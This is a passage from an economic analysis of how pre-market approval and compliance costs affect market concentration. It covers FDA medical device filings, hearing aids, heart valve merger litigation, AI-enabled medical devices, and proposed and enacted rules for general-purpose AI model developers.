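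Counts of FDA filings by company are much easier to find than sales figures, but they are not market shares. In *Report on the development of medical devices*, Minischetti and Murgia grouped about 113,000 filings from 2000 to 2022 by parent company. Of 13,502 applicants, three quarters had filed three or fewer devices, and only 368 had made any PMA filing. Medtronic accounted for 26% of the PMA filings but only 1.6% of the 510(k)s. About 98% of the PMA filings were supplements, and more than half were notices of manufacturing changes, so a company can raise its share of filings by changing its manufacturing often. A bestselling device also counts the same as one that nobody bought.

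### Other reasons for having few sellers

Several things besides approval could keep a market concentrated, and each should leave different traces.

| Cause | What to expect if it is what keeps rivals out |
|---|---|
| Approval cost | More firms enter when the regulator eases its requirements and nothing else changes |
| Patents | Entry jumps when the main patents expire, on an unchanged approval route |
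| Sales forces and surgeon training | Approved newcomers sell little until they hire or join an established sales team |
| Hospital purchasing | Approved rivals sell well only at hospitals without exclusive contracts |
| Scale in manufacturing | Small makers' unit costs stay high after approval and fall as output grows |
| Mergers | Firms disappear by being bought, while few close or fail to enter |

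Patents seem to matter more in some markets than in others. In its decision on the Zimmer deal, the European Commission gave them a limited role in orthopaedic implants and stressed training and local presence. In heart implants, Medtronic sued in 2007 over two patents, licensed to Boston Scientific, on a way to make the heart's two lower chambers contract together. MPR News' *Medtronic wins suit over Boston Scientific heart patents* (2011) reports that Medtronic won in 2011, two years after the patents expired. A start-up would find a four-year lawsuit much harder to afford.

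The FTC's conditions for the Zimmer deal suggest the agency thought FDA approval was only one of several things a replacement competitor would need. Zimmer had to give Smith & Nephew, another orthopaedic company, the US patents, manufacturing technology and stock for its partial knee, along with help in setting up production and getting FDA approvals. Biomet had to hand over its elbow implant and bone cement to DJO on similar terms and help DJO hire Biomet's sales staff. Orthopaedic devices mostly take the cheaper 510(k) route, with 11,186 510(k)s against 1,771 PMA filings in Minischetti and Murgia's data, so PMA, the most expensive kind of approval, cannot explain why so few firms sell knee implants.

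The way hospitals buy devices can shut out a firm even after its product is approved. Hospitals often buy implants through group purchasing organisations, which negotiate for many at once, and the contracts often forbid hospitals to reveal prices, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Lack of Price Transparency May Hamper Hospitals’ Ability to Be Prudent Purchasers* (2012). In February 2026 a California court ordered Medtronic to pay its rival Applied Medical almost $382 million (Law, 2026, *Medtronic ordered to pay $382m in anticompetitive surgical device lawsuit*). Applied Medical had argued that contracts with purchasing organisations made Medtronic their sole source for certain surgical devices that seal tissue with electric current.

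Mergers are the hardest cause of concentration to separate from approval. They directly reduce the number of hip and knee makers, but a costly approval process gives small firms a reason to sell to experienced ones.

### How much difference did approval make for stents?

Coronary stents allow a rough estimate. In Grennan and Town's data, an average of four makers sold them in the United States, where review is stricter, compared with 21 in Europe. But the stents that never reached the United States made up only 23% of European use.

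Suppose the four US makers had equal shares at home, for an HHI of 2,500. Suppose also that in Europe they split 77% of the market equally, and 17 small makers split the other 23% equally. The European HHI would be about 1,510. The stricter US rules would then have removed four fifths of the makers, but dropping those rules would have lowered the US HHI by only about 40%.

Even 40% is probably too high an estimate of the stricter rules' effect. Some of the stents sold only in Europe came from companies that also sold in the United States, and some small makers may have stayed away because they had no American sales force. But European makers also had to pass a review, so the comparison misses any effect that Europe's lighter rules had on concentration.

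### Hearing aids after October 2022

Hearing aids are a test of what happens when a government removes a restriction on sales. Americans generally had to buy them through a licensed professional until October 2022, when an FDA rule allowed over-the-counter sale to adults with mild to moderate hearing loss. GAO reported that the FDA reviews over-the-counter hearing aids in the same way as prescription ones, so the rule changed how firms could sell but not how their products were reviewed. If the old restriction had been the main protection for the five large makers, their market share should have fallen sharply.

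Many firms did enter. Sony launched a line of over-the-counter hearing aids, and Apple added an FDA-authorised hearing feature to its AirPods Pro earphones. Four of the five established makers, all except Demant, launched over-the-counter brands. But GN, one of the five, dropped its self-fitting model in 2024, and Sony left in April 2026. Amyn Amlani, a professor of audiology at the University of Oklahoma, pointed to stiff price competition from Apple, which already sold its earphones for other uses.

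Garden-Monheit, Ramamurti and Freer report in *Within Earshot* that a prescription pair of hearing aids cost $4,744 on average before the rule, and that an over-the-counter pair now costs a few hundred dollars or less. A recent survey by the website Hearing Tracker found that patients pay a little over $2,600 a pair on average. That is 45% less than the earlier average, but the two figures come from different sources and may not cover the same products and services.

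The five large makers' position has changed much less. In a 2025 survey, only 5.7% of people who reported hearing problems had adopted an over-the-counter product. In the same survey, 70% of first-time buyers were choosing one, but first-time buyers are a small part of everyone with hearing problems. Their choices may matter more as they replace their devices. But if the 84% estimate is right, all other makers together had at most 16% of the US market nearly four years after the rule, so the five can have lost no more than 16 percentage points, even if they had held the whole market before. That limit depends on whether earphones with a hearing feature count as hearing aids.

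The five kept their position mainly through distribution. All own retail clinics in the United States, and four run companies that help insurers decide which clinics and hearing aids to cover. An independent audiologist told The Capitol Forum that the large makers finance many independent practices. Traditional Medicare also does not pay for hearing aids, and many customers want help. In the industry's own research, almost eight in ten owners who had bought over the counter without professional assistance thought such help would have been useful.

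Most of the criticism comes from campaigners and from independent audiologists, who compete with the makers' clinics. Demant replied that its clinics and its wholesale business act independently, and Sonova said that owning clinics improves care. Neither company disputed who owns the clinics. Distribution may soon become more concentrated, because Amplifon, reportedly the world's largest hearing aid retailer, has agreed to buy GN's hearing business for $2.64 billion. There would still be five large makers, but one of them would gain a much larger retail network.

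The old restriction seems to have kept cheap hearing aids off the market, but removing it has so far done little to reduce the five makers' dominance. Garden-Monheit and her co-authors similarly called the change "necessary, but insufficient" for widespread use. We can't learn from hearing aids how a costly PMA affects a market, but they are an example of a market that has stayed concentrated without one.

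### Edwards, JenaValve and the time approval takes

Heart valves are at the other extreme. More than 100,000 Americans have severe aortic regurgitation, in which the heart's main valve leaks, and until 2026 the only treatment with FDA approval was open-heart surgery. Two small companies, JenaValve and JC Medical, were the only ones running US trials of valves for this condition that doctors could insert through an artery.

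In July 2024 Edwards Lifesciences, a large maker of heart valves, agreed to buy both companies within two days of each other. It paid $115 million for JC Medical, just under the $119.5 million threshold for notifying the competition authorities, and offered up to $945 million for JenaValve. The FTC (2026) challenged the second deal in August 2025, and a court blocked it on 9 January 2026.

Approval was central to the case. Edwards argued that other companies around the world could enter the US market and keep its prices in check. American courts accept this defence if entry would be timely, likely and large enough, and they usually take "timely" to mean within two to three years. But according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion Granting Plaintiff’s Petition for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), experts for both sides agreed that a high-risk device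 takes an average of eight and a half years from its first feasibility study to approval. A company that started immediately would reach the market in about 2034.

Edwards's side proposed a faster route in which Medtronic would buy a foreign valve, finish a feasibility study in nine months, as JC Medical had, and complete the rest in three years, as Medtronic had with an earlier valve. The judge, Rudolph Contreras, called this a rosy scenario because other evidence suggested that approval usually takes longer. One heart specialist estimated five to seven years. In hindsight, even the proposed route would have been too slow.

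| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| FDA approves JenaValve's valve | March 2026 |
| Latest date for "timely" entry by a rival | March 2028 to March 2029 |
| Best case for JC Medical's valve, which Edwards owns | 2029 |
| Medtronic's valve in the fastest scenario | about November 2029 |
| A new valve taking the average time | mid-2034 |

The companies also argued that the harm was speculative, since either valve might fail. The experts used approval rates that match those of Sertkaya and colleagues, 80.5% for JenaValve's valve, which was already under review, and 60.9% for the other, which was in a pivotal trial. Multiplying the two gives a 49% chance that both would succeed. The judge answered that Edwards would have a monopoly as soon as *either* valve was approved. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one approval is

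1 − (0.195 × 0.391) ≈ 92%

The approval process also helped create the deals. JC Medical was for sale because its parent company could no longer afford to pursue FDA approval, and had told JC Medical's chief executive to find a buyer or other funding, or close the US business. JenaValve got permission for its first US study in 2015 but did not enrol a patient in it until 2018. It paused enrolment for six months after a patient died in Europe, and could then no longer use an easier approval route for rare conditions, because new evidence suggested that the disease was too common. European regulators approved its valve in 2021. The FDA gave the valve "breakthrough" status in December 2019 (FDA, *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data*, 2026) but did not approve it for another six years.

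JenaValve also faced obstacles besides approval. It had about 12 research engineers and 12 sales staff, while Edwards had more than 9,000 manufacturing employees. An Edwards executive called JenaValve's cost per valve "astronomical", and doctors in its trials sometimes had to delay operations for lack of valves or support staff. Edwards argued that JenaValve would therefore be a weak competitor on its own and that a merger would help it win approval.

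JenaValve did win approval on its own, on 17 March, 67 days after the ruling (FDA, 2026). It announced its US launch on 1 April (Cardiac Interventions Today, 2026). It is too early to tell whether JenaValve can make enough valves at a reasonable cost, which was the other half of Edwards's argument.

JenaValve still has the only approved valve, so blocking the deal has not yet given patients a choice. They should get one when the second valve arrives, in 2029 at the earliest. JenaValve expected that valve to take 15% to 20% of its market, which would lower the HHI from 10,000 to between about 6,800 and 7,450. With the merger, the HHI would not have fallen. Competition had already helped patients before approval, because when JenaValve saw JC Medical approaching the same hospitals, it tried to speed up a trial that would let it treat more patients.

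### Approval's share, by type of market

For low-risk devices and others with light review, approval probably explains little of the concentration. In hearing aids, the best-documented case, the makers' control of clinics and insurance looks much more important than approval. In very small markets, such as vascular probes, sales may support only a few firms.

Approval is probably a minor cause of concentration in hip and knee implants compared with mergers, sales forces and surgeon training. The hip market in England and Wales was already a duopoly before the MDR raised the cost of certification in Europe. But approval can matter for other implants, since many independent firms began selling spinal implants after the FDA moved them out of Class III.

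Approval matters much more for established devices that need a PMA. Entry rose about sixfold after the moves to Class II that Rogers studied, and the stent comparison suggests that stricter rules can keep out most potential makers. But most of the makers kept out would be small, so I would attribute perhaps a fifth to two fifths of the HHI in such markets to the stricter review. That range is based mainly on stents and could be far off for pacemakers or other devices where patents and long relationships with doctors matter more.

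Approval explains most of the concentration in markets for new high-risk devices, at least for the first several years. No company could legally sell a rival to JenaValve's valve in the United States, even though foreign companies had competing products, the disease was common, and most patients had no treatment. Once several valves are approved, manufacturing costs and sales forces will probably determine how many makers survive.

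## What has approval done to the makers of AI medical devices?

In the United States, AI software used to find strokes or tumours in medical scans usually goes through the same review as a catheter or a knee implant. Its makers' experience is therefore the most direct evidence so far of how review before sale affects firms that build AI.

Copying a finished program costs almost nothing, so nearly all of its maker's costs are fixed. Development can be cheap too, and approval then makes up a large part of the total. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm*, an article on competition in health AI, cites rough estimates from unnamed industry analysts that a digital health start-up should expect to spend $75,000 to $250,000 on basic regulatory and security work, and more than $500,000 if it needs FDA clearance. If a program costs $1 million to develop and $500,000 to clear, the clearance cost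 lowers N + 1 by about 18% under the free-entry formula.

The cost can also recur, because a significant change to a 510(k) device requires a new 510(k). A developer may want to retrain its software every few months, whereas a hip implant stays the same after approval.

### Who is on the FDA's list

The FDA publishes a list of authorised devices that use AI, which had 1,614 entries by September 2026. Alshahrani (2026) analysed all of them in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA authorised 18 in 2016 and 335 in 2025. The 510(k) pathway accounted for 1,553 (96.2%), De Novo requests for 40 and the PMA route for 21. The agency's radiology reviewers handled 1,230 (76.2%), and its heart specialists handled 154. Radiology probably leads because hospitals have long stored scans in a standard digital format, which gives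 developers plenty of training data.

Each entry in the FDA's list is one authorisation, so a product can appear several times. Alshahrani estimates that the list covers about 1,195 distinct devices. About a quarter of the entries are scanners and other imaging machines, which typically use AI for tasks such as reducing image noise. The list misses some devices because the FDA compiles it mainly by searching public documents for AI terms. According to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026), none of the listed devices uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots.

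Estimates of how many firms have devices on the list depend on how researchers count subsidiaries. Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, counted every company name separately, while Alshahrani merged names that belong to the same group.

| | Alshahrani | Golshani and Joseph |
|---|---|---|
| End of period | June 2026 | December 2025 |
| Authorisations | 1,614 | 1,430 |
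| Firms | 559 | 740 |
| Firms with one authorisation | 325 (58%) | 502 (68%) |
| Share of the ten largest | 27.7% | 15.2% |

Merging the names nearly doubles the share of the ten largest firms. GE HealthCare then leads with 109 authorisations, followed by Siemens Healthineers with 96. In *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and Youn (2026) classed 474 of 576 manufacturers as start-ups and 70 as large incumbents. The start-ups held 64.9% of authorisations and the large incumbents 26.9%. This split is approximate, because Lee and Youn individually checked only the firms with the most authorisations and sorted the rest by founding year and name.

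Alshahrani calculates an HHI of 133.5 for the whole list, which would be extremely low for a market. But the figure is based on authorisations instead of sales, and it combines products that don't compete, such as ultrasound scanners and programs that find polyps. Among imaging machines with built-in AI, seven large manufacturers hold 288 of 399 authorisations, so the HHI for that group is at least 744. These firms' strength in scanners probably comes more from the hardware than from the approval of AI.

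Stroke software better shows the effect of a cheap route to market. In 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for a program that alerts stroke teams when a scan suggests a blocked artery in the brain. The grant created a new device type, and by mid-2026 the FDA had cleared 85 more devices of that type from 27 firms. Rogers's estimates imply only 21 entrants per decade for device types moved from Class III to Class II. Stroke software is exceptional, however, because it accounts for nearly half of the 181 clearances that followed all 40 De Novo grants.

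Firms that gave up do not appear on the list. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2026) reports that some manufacturers have dropped promising tools because of the cost and complexity of authorisation, and that others design products to stay outside the FDA's remit, such as by avoiding medical claims. Golshani and Joseph think the large number of firms with one product could mean either that the industry is young or that repeated approvals are too demanding for small firms. New firms are still entering the market. In 2025, 87 received their first authorisation, and half of the 559 firms in Alshahrani's study first appeared in 2023 or later.

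The law firm ArentFox Schiff argues that the FDA's growing demands over a product's lifetime will concentrate the market. Its evidence is mainly that investors' money is going to a few large deals and that hospitals prefer AI from the companies that already run their patient records. Epic alone serves more than 40% of acute care hospitals. This evidence doesn't separate the effect of FDA rules from other causes. The hospitals' preference resembles what happened with hearing aids, where the large makers kept their position through distribution.

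### Three devices with patient outcomes

A 510(k) does not require proof that patients fare better, and few makers of AI devices have produced such proof. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined all the AI devices the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for each device's name together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". They also used software to collect trial registration numbers from the FDA's public summaries, then read the registry entries manually.

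Researchers found registered trials for 34 devices (2.5%). Twelve had posted results and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to function. Most of the others measured accuracy or another indirect outcome. Three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial, compared with 12 of the 126 heart devices.

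The figure of three probably understates how much researchers know. The search would miss a trial that the FDA summary did not mention and whose published report did not name the device. The definition is also strict. Lee and Youn note that in randomised trials, polyp-detection software helped doctors find more growths that could become cancer. Under this definition, that would probably count as an indirect outcome. Nobody would expect a survival trial for some other devices, such as a scanner that uses AI to sharpen its images.

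Other reviews also found little strong evidence, although many devices have had some testing on clinical data. Alshahrani cites a study by Windecker and colleagues that found a clinical performance study for 505 of 903 devices. Stronger tests are much rarer. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* found prospective testing, in which researchers plan the test before collecting the data, for 33 of 717 radiology devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found randomised trials for six of 691 devices.

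The missing trials are part of the reason so many firms could enter, since testing a program on stored scans costs far less than following patients. A hospital choosing between 27 makers of stroke software can compare their prices and accuracy, but has little way of knowing which one leaves patients better off. As with stents, this matters most when products differ in quality. Having more firms helps buyers less if they cannot tell which products are better.

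The evidence study recommends that the FDA require registered prospective trials before clearing any Class II or Class III AI device, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026). The free-entry formula gives a rough idea of how that would affect entry. Suppose the market for stroke software has room for exactly 27 firms, each spending $3 million on development and clearance.

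| Cost of the required trial | Basis | Firms remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | Present route | 27 |
| $1.4 million | Average feasibility study in the model by Sertkaya and colleagues | 22 |
| $30.7 million | Average pivotal study in the same model | 7 |

A software trial can use scans and records that hospitals already collect, but detecting a difference in survival may take thousands of patients, so the cost could fall anywhere in this range.

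Recalls are weak evidence of whether the cheap route has let in dangerous software. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 devices in which 6% had a recall, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. Most AI devices are recent, so this rate will rise as they age. ArentFox Schiff reports that publicly traded companies made just over half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, and suggests that investor pressure to launch quickly may be to blame. Larger companies' products are probably also used in more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault.

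### A proposal to exempt radiology software

In October 2025 the radiology AI company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) review, including stroke alerts and programs that help diagnose cancer. The exemption would have let a manufacturer that already held a clearance launch further products without review if it monitored them after sale. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026.

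The requested exemption would have helped experienced firms most, and in the free-entry model, savings that only those firms receive usually do not lower prices. Patients could still have gained if the exemption had led those firms to launch products they would otherwise have shelved.

*FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, by Carey, sets out the FDA's reasons, which mostly concerned safety. One was that a past clearance does not show that a maker can develop the next product well. Over several years, the FDA had put every 510(k) for one type of software on hold, in each case partly because of weak performance tests or results, and many of the applicants already had an authorised product of this kind. The agency also rejected the argument that radiologists would readily notice errors. For example, a doctor often cannot tell a false alarm from a real cancer on a screening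 mammogram without a biopsy. The holds suggest that 510(k) review catches real problems, even though it does not require evidence about patient outcomes.

Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the exemption. The Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organisations, argued that current review filters out weak algorithms, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. Dreyer and Hillis (2026), two physicians at Massachusetts General Hospital, took the other side in *The FDA's AI Double-Talk*. They complained that the FDA had promised a more modern framework and then defended the old one, and warned that outdated rules can drive innovation abroad.

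### Updates agreed in advance

The FDA pointed Harrison.ai to an existing option, the predetermined change control plan. A maker describes in its first application the changes it expects to make to the software and how it will test them. If the FDA agrees, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. The agency finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024, but it had accepted some plans as early as 2020.

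Such a plan could let a maker pay for a submission once instead of with every update. But it may save less than it seems to, because many repeat submissions are for new uses. Aidoc has 35 entries on the list for six products, and most of the repeats extend its software to a new medical finding. At the FDA's old estimate of $123,000 to prepare a 510(k), plus the current standard fee of $28,653, the 29 repeats would have cost about $4.4 million. The Bipartisan Policy Center notes that makers still have limited ability to add uses without a new submission, so a plan might have saved only a small part of that amount.

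### Generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. The agency stresses that the paper is not guidance and changes no policy, and it leaves open whether it would need new legal powers.

The agency suggests judging risk by how far the software acts on its own and how much harm a wrong output could do. It would then assess the software somewhat as medical boards assess doctors. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes two stages. The maker first runs the program on standard tests of medical knowledge and safe behaviour, then checks it in conditions closer to practice, for example by running it on real cases without letting it affect care.

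Two of the ideas could change who enters the market:

- **More uncertainty before sale.** The FDA asks whether it could accept less evidence before launch if the maker monitored the product closely afterwards. This would move part of the cost to a time when the firm has revenue. Lenz doubts that the agency will do it, because it has accepted the same trade in principle for other devices and been reluctant to use it.
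- **Shared files on underlying models.** Many makers will build on a large model from another company. The model's developer could give the FDA a file about it, and device makers could cite the file with the developer's permission. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the device maker would still have to evaluate the finished product.

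The shared files should save small firms from documenting a model they did not build. They would also give the few companies that develop such models some power over device makers, since a developer could refuse a competitor permission to use its file. Submitting a file would be voluntary, so a developer could also choose not to.

Formal rules may be years away. Covington notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and that key guidance followed only years later. Until then, a start-up cannot tell how much evidence it will need. Stern blamed this kind of uncertainty for the pioneer's delay.

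The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and AI developers, supports weighing risk in these two ways but wants objective criteria and worked examples. It fears that sharp lines between categories would lead firms to design products around those lines instead of the actual risk. It also wants the FDA to test specific tasks and avoid broad claims of "competency".

Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, warned in 2025 that FDA policies could limit the value of AI in medicine. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he has since argued that Congress should create a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centres build and use themselves, instead of regulating them as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated. This could add many developers, but each might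 serve only its own hospital, and it would do little for a start-up that wants to sell to all the hospitals.

Other critics worry that the FDA has already loosened its rules too much. In January 2026 it relaxed its requirements for software that supports doctors' decisions. Goodman and Morgan (2026) responded in *After FDA’s pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* that research must keep up with the use of such tools.

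### Reaching patients before authorisation

The FDA is also testing a way for some makers to sell first and provide evidence later. Its TEMPO pilot covers digital devices for chronic diseases, used in a programme run by Medicare's innovation centre. The agency intends not to enforce certain requirements for these devices, including authorisation before sale, and the makers must collect and report data on patient outcomes. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the devices work for these uses.

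Dexcom, an established maker of glucose monitors, was announced as the pilot's first participant in July 2026. Its program includes AI insights for people at risk of diabetes. By September the pilot had four participants. It resembles the policy that Grennan and Town found would be best if doctors could learn as much from ordinary use as from trials. Whether doctors can learn that much depends on the data, because patients who choose to use a device may differ from those who do not.

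The pilot may also help makers get paid. Morgan Lewis (2025), a law firm, observes that makers have often struggled to get insurers to pay for such products, even with FDA authorisation, and that the Medicare programme could pay for them. But the firm says the pilot itself offers little concrete detail about the benefits for makers.

### Two sets of rules in Europe

European makers of AI devices face heavier certification under the MDR, which tends to put software in its higher classes. Under Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is Class IIa by default. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that such software is Class IIb if an error could cause serious deterioration, and Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. On that wording, stroke software that the FDA clears through a 510(k) could be in Europe's highest class.

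All three classes need certification from a notified body. In the July 2026 survey of device makers, the median costs of a quality-system certificate, a product certificate and five years of upkeep for the product certificate add up to about €300,000. For software that cost €1 million to develop, this would lower N + 1 by about 12%, before counting clinical studies.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds a second set of duties. AI counts as high-risk under the Act if it is in a device that a notified body must assess, so the device's maker must also meet requirements on matters such as training data, record-keeping and human oversight. The notified body can check compliance with both laws in one assessment, but the maker has to prepare evidence for each. Neither law makes clear when an update to software that keeps learning requires a new assessment, so a firm cannot easily predict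 how often it will have to pay for one.

The European Commission's December 2025 proposal to reform the MDR would move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's annex, so the Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly. The Commission could instead add AI requirements through the device rules. Makers would have one set of rules to follow, but their savings would depend on how much of the AI Act the Commission later added to it. The proposal would also end fixed five-year renewals, which would help software makers, but they would still have to pay to certify significant updates.

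## Would compliance costs concentrate the market for general-purpose AI models?

Makers of medical AI need authorisation because their software counts as a medical device. But neither the United States nor the European Union requires developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose AI model, such as those that power chatbots. Several proposals would change that. Their effect on the number of developers would depend on how much they add to the cost of building a model and how long approval takes.

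### Proposals to license AI models

In 2023 OpenAI publicly called for the licensing of powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the think tank CSIS. The idea returned in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced models to be "proven safe" before release. He compared it to the FDA's review of drugs, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026). The order that followed in June created only a voluntary process for developers to give the government early access to their models. In October, Geoffrey Hinton, a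 pioneer of modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system, according to Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026).

Daniel Carpenter, who co-wrote the model of how approval creates confidence among buyers, has also considered whether approval would suit AI. In *An FDA for AI?*, he and Ezell define approval regulation as a set of minimum experiments and a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They see several reasons why a simple version would fit the most advanced models badly. Regulators would struggle to say what the product is, since developers and their customers keep modifying it. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on the worst harms. Harm from a model, unlike harm from a stent, could also spread to people who never used it.

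Two proposals for a federal law would rely on outside evaluators instead. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require licensed evaluators to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk. Anthropic circulated its own draft, which leaked in October. It would let evaluators certify themselves and require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) notes that both bills would override state laws on frontier AI. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analyses it provision by provision.

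### What the current laws require

The laws that governments have passed mostly require developers to assess risks and publish information. Coverage depends mainly on a *compute threshold*, the amount of training computation above which the duties apply. The table draws on CSIS, Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).

| Law | Who has duties | Main duties |
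|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic tier | Developers of general-purpose models above about 10²³ operations | Technical documentation and a copyright policy |
| EU AI Act, upper tier | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or of models the EU designates | Also evaluating the model, reducing its risks, reporting incidents and cybersecurity |
| California's SB 53, smaller developers | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | A public report on each new model, and reports of critical incidents |
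| SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, large developers | As above, with annual revenue over $500 million | Also a published safety framework and assessments of catastrophic risk |
| Illinois's SB 315, large developers | Same thresholds | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and California's SB 53 since January 2026. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), every developer above the compute threshold must publish a transparency report, including those below the $500 million line. New York exempts accredited universities doing academic research. Fines reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois.

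None of these laws requires a regulator's approval before release. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes the logic of SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while letting the government check their claims. The requirements may become heavier. In November 2026 the Governor of California announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A Massachusetts proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

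### The cost for a leading developer

Published estimates of what these laws cost a single leading developer are scarce. Rinehart (2025) warns in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that AI legislation could cost billions of dollars in total across the economy. A rough estimate for one developer has to start with staff. A team of 50 people who each cost $400,000 a year would cost $20 million a year, which seems generous for writing a safety framework, assessing risks and reporting incidents. Extensive outside testing would add to that.

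The cost of development is better documented, though uncertain. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had been growing about 2.4-fold a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. For the models it examined in detail, staff accounted for 29–49% of development costs and hardware for most of the rest. Developers also spend money on computing beyond the final training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, most of it on experiments.

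A statement from Anthropic suggests that some final training runs cost much less than outsiders thought. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with under 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. If a chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, achieves 40% of that in practice and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million.

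The free-entry formula divides N + 1 by √(1 + C/D), where C is the compliance cost and D is the other fixed costs. The table shows the results for three values of D.

| Other fixed costs (D) | Fall in N + 1 from $20 million of compliance | Compliance cost needed for a 10% fall |
|---|---|---|
| $140 million (one training run) | 6.5% | $33 million |
| $1 billion | 1.0% | $235 million |
| $5 billion | 0.2% | $1.2 billion |

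The middle row probably best fits a company that wants to compete at the frontier, though it may be too low. If the market has room for five such companies, a 1% fall in N + 1 removes one only if the fifth was barely covering its costs. In the 2010 survey, FDA-linked stages cost makers of PMA devices about four times as much as everything else. At the same ratio, compliance for a $1 billion model would cost almost $4 billion, far more than current laws impose.

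### Computing power, talent and capital

There are already few leading developers, for reasons other than compliance costs. CSIS attributes this to computing resources, technical expertise and the ability to raise money, which only a handful of firms have. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though better algorithms have lately contributed more to models' capabilities than larger training runs.

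Developers largely choose how much to spend on these things, because a better model wins customers from a worse one. Sutton described this kind of competition, in which even a growing market may have room for only a few leading developers. Exempting every developer from every AI law would therefore be unlikely to produce many new rivals to the leaders, and the current laws are unlikely to drive out any existing ones.

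That conclusion holds for firms that train the most advanced models from scratch, but compliance costs matter more for firms that adapt someone else's model for a particular job. Such a firm might spend $2 million on development, and $0.5 million in compliance costs would then lower N + 1 by about 11%. The pattern in device markets should therefore appear first among these firms.

### Small firms that build on others' models

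The laws on general-purpose models impose few duties on firms that build on another company's model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. The AI Act also requires the original developer to give companies that build on its model the technical information they need.

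But a small firm's product can fall under a different part of the Act. A product that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, for example, counts as high-risk, and its maker has the same duties under the Act as makers of high-risk medical AI, whatever the firm's size. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, so the best cost figures are still forecasts.

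The most detailed forecast dates from 2021, when the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, led a study for the Commission before it proposed the Act. The study assumed a system that cost €170,000 to develop and estimated that the requirements would add €29,277. Certification would cost between €16,800 and €23,000. A company without a quality management system (procedures for controlling how it develops and tests products) would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set one up. The Commission used much lower figures in its impact assessment, €6,000 to €7,000 for the requirements and €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance.

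| What the maker pays for | Cost (€) | C/D | Fall in N + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and checks, Commission's figures | 9,000–14,500 | 5–9% | 2.5–4% |
| Requirements only, CEPS | 29,277 | 17% | 8% |
| Requirements and certification, CEPS (high end) | 52,277 | 31% | 13% |
| The same, plus a new quality system (low end) | 245,277 | 144% | 36% |

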